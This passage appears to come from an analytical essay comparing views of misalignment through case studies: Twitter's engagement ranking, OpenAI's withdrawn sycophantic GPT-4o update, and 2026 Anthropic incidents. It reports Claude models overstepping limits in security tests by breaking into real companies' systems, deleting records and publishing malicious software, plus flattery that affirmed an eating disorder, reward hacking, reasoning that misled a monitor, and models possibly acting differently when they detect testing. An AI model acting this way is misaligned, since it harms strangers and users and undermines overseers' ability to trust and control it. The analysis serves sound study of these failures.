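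In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and hid the page while it did so. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions they thought the author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it was hostile to a political group and how it affected their opinion of each side.

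The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological timeline, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings varied.

| Measure | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that readers felt | +0.12 |
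| Readers' opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would make the average tweet in Twitter's ranking angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the chronological timeline. An effect of 0.06 on users' preference would place the average ranked tweet above only 52% of them. Users barely preferred Twitter's selection overall, and they preferred the chronological timeline for politics.

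The ranking made readers feel more of every emotion in the survey. The researchers had expected it to make them happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms for whether people come back. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the content of the tweets.

The researchers also ran an analysis they had not planned in advance. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they built a timeline of the ten that person most wanted to see. These timelines were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, even though Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of the rated tweets.

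But users' stated preferences were also a flawed target. Nearly all the improvement came from showing people fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer that were hostile to their own. The share of tweets hostile to the other side stayed about the same. Since participants could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent", many tweets tied, and the researchers tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing people's exposure to their own side. Adding a missing term to the objective therefore helped, although the test was a simulation with very few tweets to choose from.

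Whether Twitter's ranking did what the company intended depends on what the company wanted. Its own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than with the chronological timeline. If the company wanted more time and more advertising revenue, the ranking was aligned with its creators' intentions, even though it showed people political tweets they didn't want and made them think worse of their political opponents. If the company also wanted to show people what they value, the ranking succeeded very slightly for tweets in general and failed for political ones. Presumably no engineer set out to make users angry, but an unintended side effect can easily persist when it doesn't hurt the metrics a company tracks.

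The divergence view fits this case poorly, because the system may have done what its creators wanted. The optimisation view fits better. The ranking selected for engagement, the score didn't include anger, and anger rose along with engagement. It didn't rise to the extreme that Russell's remark about omitted variables would suggest, perhaps because plenty of cheerful tweets are engaging too. The audit compared ranking with no ranking and didn't vary how strongly Twitter optimised, so it can't show whether optimising harder for engagement would have made things worse.

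The audit measured Twitter at only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The effects on readers' opinions may not last. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation. But the audit may understate the algorithm's effect on content. Years of ranking had probably already influenced the chronological timeline, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them and writers may learn to produce what it promotes.

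### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT wrote them.

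OpenAI had not set out to build a sycophantic model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values. Its published rules for how models should behave discourage sycophancy. OpenAI also removed the model quickly, which it would have had less reason to do if it had secretly wanted a flatterer, though users were complaining loudly by then.

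OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented scores shows how this could happen. Someone asks ChatGPT about a bad business plan, and it could reply candidly or with flattery.

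| Reply | Primary signal | User rating | Total with weights of 90% and 10% | Total with weights of 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.4 | 7.0 |

The model learns to flatter once the primary signal's weight falls below 62.5%, even though neither signal has changed. As in Cross and colleagues' restaurant example, the wrong weights can do harm even when nothing is missing from the objective.

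OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable results and released the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

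The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on their ratings produces a model that flatters, which then does well in a test of whether users like it. The company had in effect selected for user approval twice, once in training and again when it chose which model to release. The testers' impressions were the only evidence against the update that didn't depend on user approval.

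Both accounts of misalignment fit this case. The model departed from what its creators intended, apparently because a flattering answer scored better than a candid one. The optimisation view is more useful because it identifies something to fix. It also explains why the A/B test looked good, which we can't explain just by noting that the model departed from its creators' intentions.

The diagnosis is still uncertain, and OpenAI described it as an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Returning to the old version removed the problem, which shows that something in the update was responsible but not which part.

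### Claude on the open internet

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve secret information, the flag, from a fictional organisation's computers. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left the internet open. Anthropic had also removed the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard for such tests, and none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits.

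Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data and deleted some of its records. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed. Anthropic believes the machines belonged to security firms that install new software in isolation to examine it, but the model then entered one firm's live database.

Anthropic's first report, in July, said that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. That made the incidents look like honest mistakes by models with false information. In September Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew much of this explanation. It said the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude had written. As well as the misconfiguration, it now blamed the models' biased reasoning, which led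 them to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and their recklessness in pursuing the task.

To test for biased reasoning, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses it had received from the systems it was using, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address the question. The model could evidently recognise the evidence but misread it during the task. This matters because Shah and colleagues classify harm as misalignment rather than a mistake if the system could in principle have predicted it.

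The researchers also returned to the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, edited the transcript and let the model continue. With stronger evidence that the target was real, the share of continuations in which the model said so rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on with the plan about 45% of the time in either case. An explicit message that the system was live on the public internet was the only edit that made the model abandon its original route every time. In 22% of those continuations, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

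A reminder of the rules worked better when it was recent. When the last thing in front of the model was an instruction to leave other systems alone, it stopped immediately in 90% of continuations. When the same instruction came three steps earlier, it stopped in only 40%. This is consistent with one explanation for why agents behave inconsistently in long tasks, which is that instructions influence them less as they work. But here the influence weakened within a few steps, so the length of the text can't be the only reason. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent actions make it more likely to continue.

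The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model almost never questioned this assumption, though it was much less likely to proceed when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it discovered its mistake. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped by luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried several times to abandon its task. Across the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the model had done and no goal beyond finishing the exercise.

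The optimisation view seems to fit this recklessness well, but two details count against it. The task was to find the flag, and its objective took no account of harm to strangers. These models also pursued a goal for 10 to 34 hours and found ways round obstacles, so they look more like optimisers than the other three systems do. But Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had no flag to find. The attack did not score higher than the wanted behaviour, so by that test the task's objective was not at fault. A model that optimised only for finding the flag would also have had no reason to stop on learning that a system was real.

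The fault may instead lie in the objectives used in training, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suspects that flawed training tasks, including some that a model could pass only by cheating, were partly responsible. When the company checked its tasks in the spring, it found problems in over 10% of them. It later trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that invited reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of another company's security incident, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This shows that flawed rewards can produce such behaviour, but does not establish that they did so in Mythos 5. If the rewards had consistently encouraged biased reasoning, its milder forms should have become more common during Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, but they did not. The September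 assessment found no single root cause.

Leaving some tasks out of training may also have mattered. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and that rewarded the model only for accepting this. Like OpenAI, Anthropic released the version that people preferred using. Its employees found the version trained without these tasks more usable, and the company worried that the tasks made the model lazy. Tests at the time showed the released version behaving slightly worse, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers the decision a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a half-trained Mythos 5 with more tasks of this kind. The resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released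 model.

The divergence view therefore describes these incidents more accurately, because it doesn't require one flawed objective to explain them all, but it is also less informative. To prevent a repeat, Anthropic has had to deal separately with the open connection, the missing limits in the instructions, the training tasks and the monitoring. The monitoring had a related weakness, as one of the company's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning, which asserted that everything was simulated, but about 50% when given the actions alone.

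A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that a model can exceed its intended limits without such a misconfiguration. The testers deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, and it still went beyond those limits in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Christiano cited this case in Toronto.

In Anthropic's simulations, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are newer models. The newer models took such actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can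 tell they are being tested.

### What the record leaves out

All four cases came to light because something went wrong. Many other systems presumably rely on flawed proxies that, like some of the flawed rewards Pan and colleagues tested, do too little harm for anyone to investigate. The four cases therefore can't show how often a flawed objective leads to failure. Anthropic searched far more widely, scanning about 481 million records of its models' activity, and found no other incidents as serious as these. But most of those records did not involve a model with both an open internet connection and a reason to misuse it, so the search doesn't give a useful rate either.

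The record may also be biased towards the optimisation view, because failures caused by a bad written objective are easier to diagnose. An auditor can find out that software predicts cost, compare cost with illness and identify the fault, but nobody can look up the goal or habit that a network has learned. Failures caused by bad written objectives will therefore tend to be over-represented among the failures that people think they understand.

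Independent researchers diagnosed the problems in the health algorithm and Twitter's ranking. In the other two cases, the main account of the causes comes from the company responsible, which holds the evidence and decides what to publish. A company may be more comfortable blaming one reward signal or a partner's mistake than its own decision to release a product. Both companies admitted to poor decisions, and Anthropic judged its models more harshly in its revised account than in its first. But it replaced the first account after only six weeks, and the second could change too. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

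Only the Twitter audit compared what a live system showed people with what the same people would have seen without it. The health researchers simulated their corrections on past records, and Anthropic replayed edited transcripts. OpenAI could have come closer to a proper comparison by retraining the update without the thumbs-up signal and checking whether the model still flattered people.
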